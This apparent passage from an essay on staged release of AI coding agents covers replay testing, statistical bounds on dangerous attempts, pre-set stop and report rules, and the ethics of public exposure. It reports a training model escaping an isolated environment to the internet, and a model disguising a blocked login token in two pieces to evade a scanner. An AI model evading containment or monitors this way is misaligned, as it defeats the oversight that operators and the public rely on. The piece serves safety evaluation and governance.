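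Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and services that have since changed. The unreleased model also can't safely use the live systems, since it might cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI used about 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents and had another model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. When the simulator had access to the original code and past responses, the third model chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, it did so 11.6% of the time.

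Replay can't show that dangerous attempts are rare enough. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and the coding agent's limit of 1 in 36.5 million episodes is about 180 times lower. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Old conversations also can't include the new uses people will find for a more capable model.

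Replay is most useful for the more common precursors. The developer can predict their rate before each stage, then compare the prediction with the actual rate. If actual rates are up to 21 times higher than predicted, the developer should divide the number of replayed episodes by at least 21 when counting them as evidence, so 110 million would count as about 5 million at most.

### When to stop, restart the count and report

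Before the first stage begins, a developer should write down how it will respond to each kind of event, because it will be tempted to explain away bad news once users depend on the agent. For the coding agent, the rules could look like this.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe, or a dangerous attempt that the safeguards missed | Suspend all use |
| A dangerous attempt that the safeguards stopped | Stop expanding and recalculate the bound |
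| More precursors than replay predicted | Stop expanding until the cause is clear |
| A new model, wider access or a weaker safeguard | Restart the count, or discount the old episodes |
| A monitor that detects less than the developer assumed | Recalculate the value of all earlier episodes |

The first rule is strict because missed attempts should be very rare. An agent exactly at its limit would make about seven attempts in 256 million episodes, and the safeguards would miss an average of 0.007 attempts. The chance of a missed attempt during the staged release would therefore be about 1 in 140. If one occurs, it's more likely that the safeguards are worse than the developer thought than that the developer was unlucky, even if the attempt did no damage.

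After one stopped attempt, the developer needs at least 173 million episodes instead of 110 million, and the count restarts if the developer changes the agent. Bishop and colleagues cite a result that the total number of accidents stays limited if developers have some chance of removing the defect responsible after each accident or near miss. They caution that repairs to a machine-learning system may only make its failure rate fluctuate.

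OpenAI has applied rules of this kind to training. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes another case, in which the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. A developer should also decide in advance what evidence would end such a pause, because otherwise it may end the pause under commercial pressure.

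Outsiders need enough information to repeat the calculation. After each stage, the developer should report the number of episodes, its values for q and s, the attempts that safeguards stopped or missed, the precursors counted under their original definitions, and any change to the model or its access. Refresher's *ChatGPT skrývá vlastní chyby. Společnost OpenAI o problému nyní promluvila* reports that OpenAI now publishes individual cases of misbehaviour but warns that they don't show such behaviour is common. Readers could judge how common it is if OpenAI also published how many episodes it had reviewed.

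Existing reporting duties can miss precursors. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that AI agents filling a German wiki doesn't clearly fit either category.

### The public as test subjects

Staged release exposes people to a system before anyone has shown that it is safe. Critics of self-driving car trials object that other road users never agreed to take part, and that a clean record so far doesn't make the trials fair to them. The same objection applies to the coding agent, because a hospital's patients don't choose the software that sets their doses, and keeping the first stage small doesn't help any patients who are harmed.

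The usual reply is that some failures appear only in real use, such as those OpenAI saw while using its long-running model internally. In one case, after a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and later rejoined them. OpenAI reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the model after a pause.

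That example supports limited use by a company's own employees much more than it supports a public release. Employees know that the system is experimental, and their employer can watch every episode. But they can't consent on behalf of outsiders, who can be harmed even without a public release, as when agents with no public users attacked Hugging Face. The first stages should therefore run without access to systems where a mistake could hurt anyone else.

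Some public exposure is hard to avoid after internal use, because employees don't use an agent the way hospitals and banks do. Keeping each stage small limits the damage from a fault shared by all instances, such as a bad update, because fewer instances are running. But a single instance with access to the wrong system can still cause a catastrophe. Before granting such access, the developer needs evidence from staged attempts and from reviews of the agent's permissions. Even a long clean record on easier work doesn't justify granting it.
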